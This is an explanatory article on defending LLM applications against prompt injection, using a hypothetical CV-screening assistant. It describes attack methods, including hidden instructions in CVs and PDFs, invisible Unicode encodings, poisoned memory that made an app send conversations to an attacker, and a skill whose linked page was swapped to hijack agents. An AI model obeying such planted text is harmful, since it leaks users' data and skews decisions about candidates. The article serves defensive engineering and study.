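# Handling user-supplied content as untrusted input in AI applications: validation, privilege separation and guardrails

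## Why a language model does not keep instructions and data apart

Handling user-supplied content as untrusted input means building an application on the assumption that any text, image, file or link it receives may come from someone trying to misuse the application. Web developers have done this for decades, but it is harder in an application built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it works on as ordinary language, so a model told to summarise a document may instead carry out a request written in the document. Untrusted content here means anything the model reads that someone other than the application's developer could have written or altered.

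In a hypothetical example, a company adds a CV assistant to its recruitment software. The assistant accepts CVs as pasted text, PDFs, photos or links. It scores and summarises each one against a job description, then emails a shortlist to the hiring manager.

### How an application builds a prompt

The model behind the CV assistant takes a single input, the prompt, which the application has to assemble from parts written by different people. The developer wrote the system prompt, which comes before the user's content and contains standing instructions such as the scoring criteria and the length of a summary. A recruiter typed the request, and the candidate wrote the CV.

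Instructions and data still look separate in the application's code. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual interface, in which the application gives the model library a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or tool) and some content. The library applies a chat template, which combines the messages into one text with a marker where each one joins the next. A tokenizer then splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. All later computation is over this one sequence. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the end and repeats.

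A conventional language model has one embedding per token, as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, so the embedding does not record who wrote the token. The word "reject" has the same embedding in the developer's criteria as in the candidate's cover letter. Role markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the model must infer from context which text they apply to. Many tokens appear in both system prompts and user messages. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 ordinary user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokenizer.

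Later layers of the model mix the parts further through an operation called attention, in which each position in the sequence draws on the positions before it. The state that determines the next token is therefore a weighted sum of contributions from the developer's text and the candidate's. Some models lose the separation even earlier. According to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the template of Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, has no system role and joins the developer's text to the user's turn.

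### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in content that it was meant to treat as data. The programmer Simon Willison popularized the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), using an example from Riley Goodside. Goodside told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to produce a mocking phrase instead, and GPT-3 did so. Willison later credited the term to a post from four months before his own, in which another user asked about an "equivalent of sql injection" for services built on GPT-3.

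In direct injection, the person using the feature writes the instruction, as when a recruiter types a request designed to override the developer's scoring criteria. In indirect injection, a third party puts the instruction in content that the model reads later, as when a candidate hides a sentence in a CV. The candidate needs no account and never sees the model's reply.

Both differ from jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to explain something its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) objected that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection, and proposed that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish the two less sharply and allow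 that a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection. The difference matters to a developer mainly because it affects who can fix the problem. A hidden sentence asking for a high score is a problem only because of where it came from, and its content is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it no reason to ignore that sentence.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the recruitment software looks up a candidate by surname, and its programmer builds the query by pasting whatever the candidate typed into a line of SQL. The database receives one string and parses all of it. If the "surname" contains characters that have a meaning in SQL, the database can parse part of it as a command, and the candidate may be able to read or change other people's records.

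The cure is a parameterised query. The program first sends the query with a gap in it:

`SELECT score FROM candidates WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this line and settles its structure: one table, one condition and one empty slot. The program supplies the surname separately, after parsing is over. The database therefore only compares the surname with the stored ones, whatever characters it contains, so nobody has to recognise a malicious surname.

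Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare this with older failures of the same kind, such as buffer overflows, in which data runs over into memory that controls a program. They conclude from this history that "detection lost and structure won", but also explain why the structural fix does not carry over to language models. A parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar, but natural language has no grammar that would allow this. "Send me your references by Friday" is an instruction when a recruiter writes it to a candidate, and data when a model is given the same email to summarise. Most developers write prompts with a gap for such content, but the gap exists only in the application's code, which fills it and passes the result to the model as one text.

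*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a further difference. A surname should never act as a command, but users often want a model to pick up new instructions as it works, from a manual or a tool description. Preventing all outside text from steering the model would stop attacks, but it would also stop much useful work. Days after publicising the term "prompt injection", Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

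### An inherently confusable deputy

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's David C argues that an LLM contains no data and no instructions, "only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions and marking content as data all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not have.

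David C suggests comparing an LLM to a confused deputy instead. This is an older security term for a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM is what the NCSC calls an "inherently confusable deputy", with a weakness that no repair removes. Developers can only make successful attacks rarer and limit what they achieve. David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

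The damage a model can do when it mistakes data for instructions depends on its tools. A tool is a function that the application runs for the model, such as sending an email or querying a database. The model outputs the function's name and the values to pass to it, and the application executes the call. An agent is a model that chooses and calls tools over several steps. Each result goes back into the prompt and may bring in more untrusted content. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

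If the model writes something false, a person can still check it, as a recruiter can compare a glowing summary with the CV, but nobody can take back an email that has sent forty candidates' details to the wrong address. In one case analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a single reading of planted text in a document or website altered the stored memories of the ChatGPT app for macOS, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. False text is not always less harmful than a wrong action, though. The CV assistant's score helps to decide who gets an interview, so a candidate can profit from a false score without any tool call.

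Even a defence that rarely fails on a single attempt is a poor barrier to an attacker who can keep trying, for example by submitting a hundred CVs. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for its Claude Opus 4.5 model in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted for longer than chance would suggest.

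### Measuring the separation

The claim that models do not separate instructions from data was for some time an explanation without a measurement. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, supplied one. They treat a model *g* as a function with two arguments, an instruction and some data, which returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. Let *s* be a task, *d* the data for it, and *x* a probe, a short request unrelated to the task. The separation score is

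sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

where D measures how different two distributions are and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. The formula compares what the model does with the probe among the data and what it does with the same probe among the instructions. A model that merely glues its two arguments together in sequence behaves identically in both cases and scores zero.

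Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the paper uses a proxy. Each probe has a "witness", a word that almost certainly appears in the output if the model answers the probe and almost certainly does not otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, the probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". The proxy score is based only on cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those cases where the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data instead. The test set, called SEP, has 9,160 such items.

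Nine models of the time scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). Of the probes that Phi-3-mini answered as instructions, it also answered 86.7% when they appeared in the data. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and within a family they often did worse, perhaps because they can handle the main task and the probe at once. Careful wording of the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test items, which may have inflated its score. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their utility, the share of probes they answered when they were supposed to, fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

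Zverev and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the score. They put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's turn, but chat models are trained to answer users, so telling a user about crows is not obviously a fault. The test therefore measures separation but does not directly measure how easily an attacker gets in.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested newer commercial models with SEP-based injections in six styles of attack. They delivered the data through a tool, the channel those models are supposed to trust least. The injected request succeeded in 52.6% of cases on GPT-5 and 74.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. These are attack success rates and can't be converted into separation scores. Attacks on the same two models succeeded far less often, in 0.2% and 2.3% of cases, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to divert an agent into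 harmful tool calls.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) draws a distinction that may explain the gap. A model can resist an injection because it recognises that the text came from a tool, or because the text resembles attacks it met in training. Only the first kind of resistance would extend to attacks nobody has seen before, and the paper's evidence suggests that current models rely on the second. Ye et al. trained simple classifiers to identify a role from a model's internal state, using identical text under different role labels, then applied them to text whose style did not match its label. The classifiers identified text that sounded like a user's as a user's, whatever its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. If the paper is right, the CV assistant is vulnerable,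 because a polite request for a favourable summary looks much more like a stray question about crows than like an order to steal files.

Models are no more predictable when the developer's instructions conflict with the user's, as they do in direct injection. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models and found that separating system and user prompts did not reliably determine which instructions took priority, even for simple formatting rules. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON, a structured data format, or in plain prose. Each model met either requirement more than 94% of the time when given it alone. When the two conflicted, models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. Training can also lead models to rely on the wrong cues. *The Illusion of Role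 Separation* (2025) reports that models trained to tell roles apart relied on the type of task and on how close a passage was to the start of the text.

Changing the model's architecture helps somewhat. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so "reject" has a different embedding in a CV than in the system prompt. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of ordinary models with the same training. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one injection benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

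Pant and colleagues argue that no training within the ordinary design can guarantee complete protection. Part of their proof shows a limit on how accurately any detector could tell from the model's internal representations whether a passage is trusted or untrusted. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector would still be wrong 5% of the time. The other part is a counting argument. An attacker can reword or re-encode a request in endlessly many ways, but training covers only finitely many, and good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

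The overlap is certain for single tokens, but the paper assumes it for the context-dependent states that steer a model. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that any particular attack will succeed. In the paper's experiment, the two small models refused the harmful requests under all five injection techniques. The theorem does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or designs in which something outside the model decides whether a tool may run. For example, the CV assistant can use ordinary code that stores the hiring manager's address and blocks any attempt to send the shortlist elsewhere.

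## Deciding what to trust and what an attacker could gain

Code that stops the CV assistant from emailing a shortlist to a new address works only if someone has already decided to trust the stored address but not an address in a CV. Making such decisions for a whole application produces a threat model, a written account of who might attack it, how and why. The developer lists everything that reaches the model, notes who could have written each item, and labels it trusted or untrusted. The developer then lists what the model can read and do, and assumes that the author of any untrusted item can use all of those abilities.

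### Listing the sources and their authors

The list covers typed text, pasted text, files, images, fetched web pages, tool results and stored memory (notes that the application saves in one session and gives to the model in a later one). A "trusted" label means the model may act on instructions in the item. The model may use untrusted items only as material to work on, and their factual claims need checking too, because a candidate who wants a high score can invent a degree as easily as hide an instruction.

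Trust labels depend on who wrote the text, and one source can have several authors. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for planted instructions and recorded who had put them there. Site operators were responsible for 80.6%. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had contributed to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. A page on a reputable job board may therefore contain a stranger's text, so a list of approved websites does not establish who wrote the text a model reads. The company's own database has the same problem, because its "cover letter" field holds whatever the candidate typed.

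*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that restricts the code an agent can run. Its untrusted components include files, web pages, tool outputs, the cloud-hosted model and any code the model writes. The model is untrusted because it may be malicious or may already have followed instructions in hostile text. In the CV assistant, a summary of a CV therefore needs the same label as the CV.

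Developers easily overlook this when the application stores the model's output. *ASTELD* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an agent with access to private data on its user's device, and notes that an attacker's text can make the agent alter its memory files, so the attack survives a restart. If the CV assistant saved its summaries and consulted them for later vacancies, a sentence from one CV could reappear months later as if the company had written it.

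A source can also change after someone has approved it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration with a "skill", a package of instructions that users add to an agent. Researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files were harmless but which sent agents to a documentation page the researchers controlled. After the skill passed review, they added harmful instructions to that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about 12%, relied on at least one outside source of instructions that might change in this way. A link in a CV carries the same risk, because the candidate can edit the page after the application has checked it.

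### The user's own message

Developers usually label the user's message as trusted because an assistant that ignored its user's requests would be useless, and because people who misuse a personal assistant mostly gain access to things they already own.

The second part of this reasoning fails when the application has more access than the user. Suppose the CV assistant reads the candidate database through a single account that covers every department. A recruiter in sales could then use it to look up applicants for a job in finance. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which proposes checks on tool calls outside the model, assumes that an attacker may control the task and so treats the whole prompt as untrusted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised, and advises security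 teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. The application should therefore trust the recruiter's request only within the recruiter's own permissions, which it has to check itself.

Honest users cause a different problem when they paste in someone else's words. If a recruiter copies a candidate's email into the chat and asks for a reply, the message has two authors. An application with only one text box can't separate the recruiter's words from the candidate's. It must either give the whole message the lower trust label, which prevents it from acting on the recruiter's request, or ask the recruiter to put outside text in a separate field.

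### Listing what the model can do

David C argues that once a system calls tools based on a model's output, the impact of prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the CV assistant, this would be like giving a candidate the assistant's own login, which would let them read every CV in the batch, set scores, write summaries, fetch web pages and send email from a company address.

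An attacker could read the system prompt. SC Media reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the prompt and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. Scoring criteria can be trustworthy as instructions even if they are not confidential.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models a dishonest applicant who has full control over a PDF and knows that employers use automated screening, but cannot see the prompt or query the system. A hostile recruiter has an advantage because they can try a request, read the answer and try again.

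The completed table for the CV assistant might look like this:

| Source | Possible authors | Label | What a hostile author could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scoring criteria | Developer | Trusted, but not secret | Full control, which the developer already has |
| Job description | Hiring manager, or the author of any text the manager copied | Trusted once a member of staff has read it | Criteria that favour one candidate |
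| Recruiter's typed request | Recruiter, or someone using the recruiter's account | Trusted within the recruiter's permissions | Other departments' candidates, altered scores |
| Text the recruiter pastes | Candidate, referee or agency | Untrusted | A better score, other candidates' details |
| CV as text, PDF or photo | Candidate, or anyone who edited it for them | Untrusted | A better score, other candidates' details |
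| Page behind a link | Site owner, contributor or commenter, at any time | Untrusted | The same, with text that changes after a check |
| Database record | Whoever filled in each field | The label of that author | Depends on the field |
| Saved summary | The model, after reading a CV | Untrusted | Influence over later vacancies |

### The lethal trifecta

Some capabilities are much more dangerous in combination than separately. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent read the private data and send it out.

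The last condition is easy to meet by accident. Any tool that makes a web request can pass data to an attacker, even if it only loads an image, because the requested address can contain the stolen text. A link can do the same if the user clicks it. The CV assistant's link reader therefore counts as external communication, even though it seems only to bring information in.

By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of examples of such attacks, including ones against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could leave. They cannot do this for people who combine tools themselves, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, makes combining them easy. GitHub's official MCP server met all three conditions on its own. It could read public issues that anyone could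 file, read private code, and publish changes that exposed that code.

More often, the conditions come from different tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. Text planted in any one of them can then draw data from all the others. Reviewing the tools one at a time does not reveal this risk. In an example from *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026), one MCP server fetches web pages and another opens local files, and both work correctly. A hostile page can lead to a stolen file only because the same agent uses both servers. A threat model therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach in a session.

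The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an application can pass it and still be unsafe. An agent with no private data and no way to send data out could still delete files on a stranger's instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* uses a wider definition of harm from injection, which covers both sending private data to an unauthorised destination and triggering an action that the agent had no permission to take. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* adds that an agent that meets all three conditions can do harm while following its task, even without an attacker. The advice to avoid the combination is also hard to follow, because an assistant that reads and answers email meets all three conditions by design, as does the CV assistant.

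### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
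- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking, so the rule covers destructive actions as well as theft. If a task needs all three properties and can't be split by starting a new session with an empty context, the agent should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them.

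Meta uses an email assistant as an example. Without [A], the assistant reads messages only from trusted senders, so the attack never reaches it. Without [B], it runs in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. Without [C], it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for example by starting with web access and no private data, then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

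The CV assistant has all three properties. It must read CVs from strangers, and it can't compare candidates without their details, so [C] is the natural property to restrict. Ordinary code can fix the recipient of the shortlist. The assistant also has to fetch every linked page before it sees other candidates' details, and make no web requests afterwards.

Even then, a hidden sentence in a CV could raise the applicant's score. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address "lower consequence outcomes" such as misinformation in a response, but a false score is not a minor outcome for the other applicants.

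The published diagram was more absolute than the text. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it labelled each overlap between two circles "Safe" and only the centre "Danger". Whether an agent with two properties is safe depends heavily on what the developer counts as sensitive. An agent that reads the open web and edits a public help page has [A] and [C], and a stranger could make it publish false instructions. The rule catches this only if the developer has listed the help page as a sensitive system.

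Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property. Evoke Security (2025) objects that approval moves the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning, and acknowledges that approval works poorly for background processes. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its current task needs.

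### Lowering privileges to match the author

David C relays a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers should therefore have only the tools that the company would give to strangers.

This rule makes the labels in the table more precise. A candidate may submit an application and perhaps see its status, but may not read other people's CVs or send email as the company, so the model should not be able to do those things while it is reading the candidate's CV. When a prompt contains text from two authors, the model should keep only the privileges they share. Some systems attach such labels to data and track them automatically as the agent works.

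Applied strictly, the rule would stop the CV assistant from comparing candidates. Applicants may not read each other's CVs, so a model that sees two CVs has more access than either author. The developer can have the model score each CV in a separate session and leave the ranking to ordinary code, or accept comparison as a known exception to the rule. Comparing CVs in one session is a practical risk, since *ResumeShield* (2026) cites research in which planted text hijacked a model's decision when it compared documents.

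A candidate has no right to set their own score, but the model has to base the score on what the candidate wrote. Limiting the model's privileges can stop text in a CV from giving an attacker access to other people's data or the email tool, but it can't stop that text from influencing the candidate's score.

### How common attacks are

A threat model also needs some idea of how likely each attack is, but the evidence is mixed. The August 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications was the first to draw on a large record of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranked first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs). Excessive agency rose from sixth place, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth.

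According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used classifiers to identify the 6,639 that were detailed enough to sort. It based three-quarters of each ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on the incidents, so that a single noisy year of data could not override the vote.

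Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten if incidents alone had decided the ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the OWASP document calls this a "defense effect". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, or if databases recorded injections under their results, such as a data leak. Prompt injection's first place mostly reflects practitioners' judgement. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top by incidents. A developer who worries only about stolen data may therefore be neglecting false scores.

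Searches of live websites show that people plant instructions for AI systems, though mostly crude ones. Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Many were meant to make AI systems produce rubbish, and others were defensive, such as demands not to reuse personal information. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or a system prompt, while 48 promoted job candidates. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections with unusual wording.

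In 5,200 trials, 13 models asked to summarise web pages rarely followed the instructions in those pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. These trials used text already found on the web, so they do not show how models would fare against a determined attacker.

Google also scanned Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most appeared to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and Google found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published. Its scan left out most social media.

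Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more ambitious attempts in its monitoring data. One scam page contained 24 injection attempts aimed at automated ad reviewers, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working. It also found a personal website with hidden instructions for AI systems to rate the site's owner as extremely qualified. The CV assistant would read such a page if the owner linked to it in a CV.

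CVs contain planted text far more often than web pages do. Zhang and colleagues analysed 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. An employer with 300 applicants could expect about three. More than 90% of the injections were hidden skills, keywords or invented experience, with no explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues count this material as prompt injection, but it is concealed false data because it gives the model no instruction to obey. Fewer than one CV in a thousand would then contain hidden instructions.

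Applicants have a practical reason to prefer false data to injected instructions. *ResumeShield* notes that many recruitment systems extract fields such as skills and employers before scoring a CV, so an invented qualification can reach the scoring stage when an instruction would not. It also cites controlled experiments in which planted self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when applicants were of similar quality and few of them cheated, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

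## Checking text, files, images and links before the model reads them

Before a model reads a submission, ordinary code can enforce a size limit, a file type or a permitted network address, with the same result every time. It can also bring the text the model receives closer to what a person sees on the page, but none of these checks can determine whether a sentence is an attack.

### Typed and pasted text

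A length limit on each field is the simplest check. It blocks very long inputs, but an injected request for a high score fits in ten words, so no useful limit would keep it out.

Pasted text can also contain invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that only control layout or join letters and have no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found 130 that left no visible trace. A tokenizer may still turn these characters into tokens, so a model can receive text that the recruiter who pasted it never saw.

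*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models act on such text. Graves used two invisible encodings to hide instructions in trivia questions, with each instruction asking for a particular wrong answer, and graded 8,308 outputs from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Without tools or any hint about the encoding, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running Python code, which lets a model write its own decoder, they did so in 0% to 11% of cases. Rates approached 100% only when the system prompt also pointed out the hidden characters, and a candidate who controls only a CV can't change the system prompt. The risk to the CV assistant is therefore small while it has no code tool, though later models may be better at decoding.

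Invisible characters are easy to remove, but deleting all of them would damage legitimate text. Some Indic scripts and many emoji need zero-width joiners to display correctly, so a filter that removes every invisible character could garble an applicant's name. Graves recommends removing the obsolete Tags block of characters and any suspicious sequence of zero-width characters. One of the two encodings uses eight invisible characters for each hidden letter, so even a two-word instruction produces a run of about a hundred, which ordinary writing does not contain.

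Normalisation converts different versions of a character into one. A common form, NFKC, turns full-width and stylised letters into plain ones. It does not remove zero-width characters or merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". It can also lose meaning, for example by turning a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so the application should keep the original for the recruiter. OWASP (2024) tells developers to watch for such transformations during validation. If the application normalises a text after checking it, the result may contain something that the check would have refused.

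### Files

OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* recommends, for example, that an application collecting CVs accept only docx and pdf files. The CV assistant also takes photos, so its developer would add one or two image formats and refuse everything else. A list of forbidden types is much weaker because the developer has to think of every dangerous one.

The sender chooses the file's name and can set the Content-Type header, which gives the file's type during upload, so neither proves what the file is. The application can compare the file's first bytes with the signature of the expected format, but OWASP warns that attackers easily get past this check too, so the application should not rely on it alone. A stronger test is to use a parser that accepts only the expected format and rejects the file at the first serious error.

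OWASP also advises replacing the filename with a random one, since some names can overwrite files or confuse the operating system. Replacing it also helps protect the language model, because the candidate could write an instruction in the filename, and the model would read it if the CV assistant included the original name in its prompt. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes in a case study of a file assistant that the attacker controls filenames as well as contents.

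Size limits have to apply to the file after decompression. A docx file is a ZIP archive of XML documents, and a small archive can expand to fill a server's disk. The application should count bytes as it unpacks the file and stop at the limit, because an attacker can falsify the size stated in the archive.

Parsers are complicated programs, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in one to run the attacker's code. The parser should therefore run in an isolated process with no network connection, no passwords and no access to other candidates' files, under strict limits on memory and time. An attacker who takes over the parser can then do little except return false text. OWASP advises running uploads through an antivirus program or a sandbox, if one is available, and keeping libraries up to date. Antivirus software looks for malicious code, so it won't catch a sentence asking for a high score.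 OWASP also warns that public scanning services can leak data, which matters for documents containing names and addresses.

The isolated process should return only plain text and images of the pages, leaving out macros, scripts and embedded files. The model should receive these converted versions and never the original, because two programs can extract different text from the same PDF. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) placed text outside a page's outer boundary and found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, ignored it, while ChatGPT could read it when given the file. An application that checks pdftotext's output but sends the original PDF to a model provider can therefore miss text that the model reads.

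### Text that a person cannot see

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. A typical command places characters at given coordinates in a given font, size and colour. A viewer runs the commands to display the page, but a text extractor mostly collects the characters and ignores how they would look. White words on a white background therefore appear in the extracted text just as black ones do.

A document's author can also hide text by making it tiny or transparent, covering it with a picture, or placing it off the page. A doctored font can display blank or misleading shapes in place of the stored characters. Web pages allow most of the same tricks. A rule against white text would miss these other tricks, so Murray's tool, PhantomLint, compares the text stored in the file with what a reader would see, however the text is hidden.

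PhantomLint splits a document into short blocks of text and looks for wording that resembles known injections. It turns the part of the page containing each suspicious block into an image and reads the words in it with optical character recognition (OCR). If suspicious words appear in the file but not in the OCR result, the tool counts them as hidden. OCR can sometimes read text too faint for a person to see, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

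The tool caught every hiding method in 26 purpose-made documents. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, all caused by OCR errors such as misread non-English letters. It also found the hidden text in all 113 real documents known to contain it, 65 of them CVs. However, Murray had found most of those documents by searching the web for phrases common in injections, and the tool looks for similar phrases, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch unusual wording. Checking one of the real documents, which were mostly short CVs, took about 44 seconds on a laptop, which is acceptable for recruitment but would be slow in a chat.

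When an application extracts the text from a PDF, it loses the evidence that some of that text was hidden. To test how much this matters, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a trained injection detector from Meta, caught about 25% of the injected test files when it received only the extracted text. A detector that used both the text and the drawing commands caught 971 of 973. The comparison favors the second detector because it had trained on files from the same generator. The second detector also failed on attacks that spread the instruction through the text as an acrostic. The benchmark contains no scans, no naturally occurring documents and no attackers who adapt to the detector.

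The better detector also wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files (4%). At that rate, if three of 300 job applicants hide something, as in the real CVs that Zhang and colleagues studied, it would also flag about 12 honest applicants. Many of the clean test files were designed to resemble injected ones, so the rate on ordinary CVs could be lower. Even so, a mismatch is a poor reason to reject an applicant automatically.

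PhantomLint's phrase search creates a larger problem for the CV assistant, because most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found listed skills or experience and gave no instructions. A hidden list of programming languages looks like any other, so a tool that compares only suspicious passages would skip it. People were also hiding such text in CVs before generative AI became widespread. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), a Japanese website's account of the study, about 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs contained it between 2019 and 2023.

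The application should therefore compare the image of the whole page with the text extracted from it. ぱふぅ家のホームページ describes two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built and that hireEZ now uses in its product. One looks for text that is very small or close to its background colour, then asks a model whether the content is meant to influence selection. The other gives a model both the page image and the extracted text to compare. That model also reads the hidden text and might follow instructions in it. OCR followed by an ordinary word-by-word comparison avoids that risk but produces more false differences.

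A simpler option is to give the model only the words that OCR finds on the page image. Hidden text then never reaches the model, so nobody has to decide what it was for. But OCR can misread names and dates, which could unfairly lower a score, so the application might use the text extracted from the file wherever it matches the OCR output and show the recruiter any differences. Comparing the two also works for scanned CVs, which often contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. A rule against invisible text would flag every CV with such a layer, but the comparison would find the same words in the layer and on the page.

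### Images

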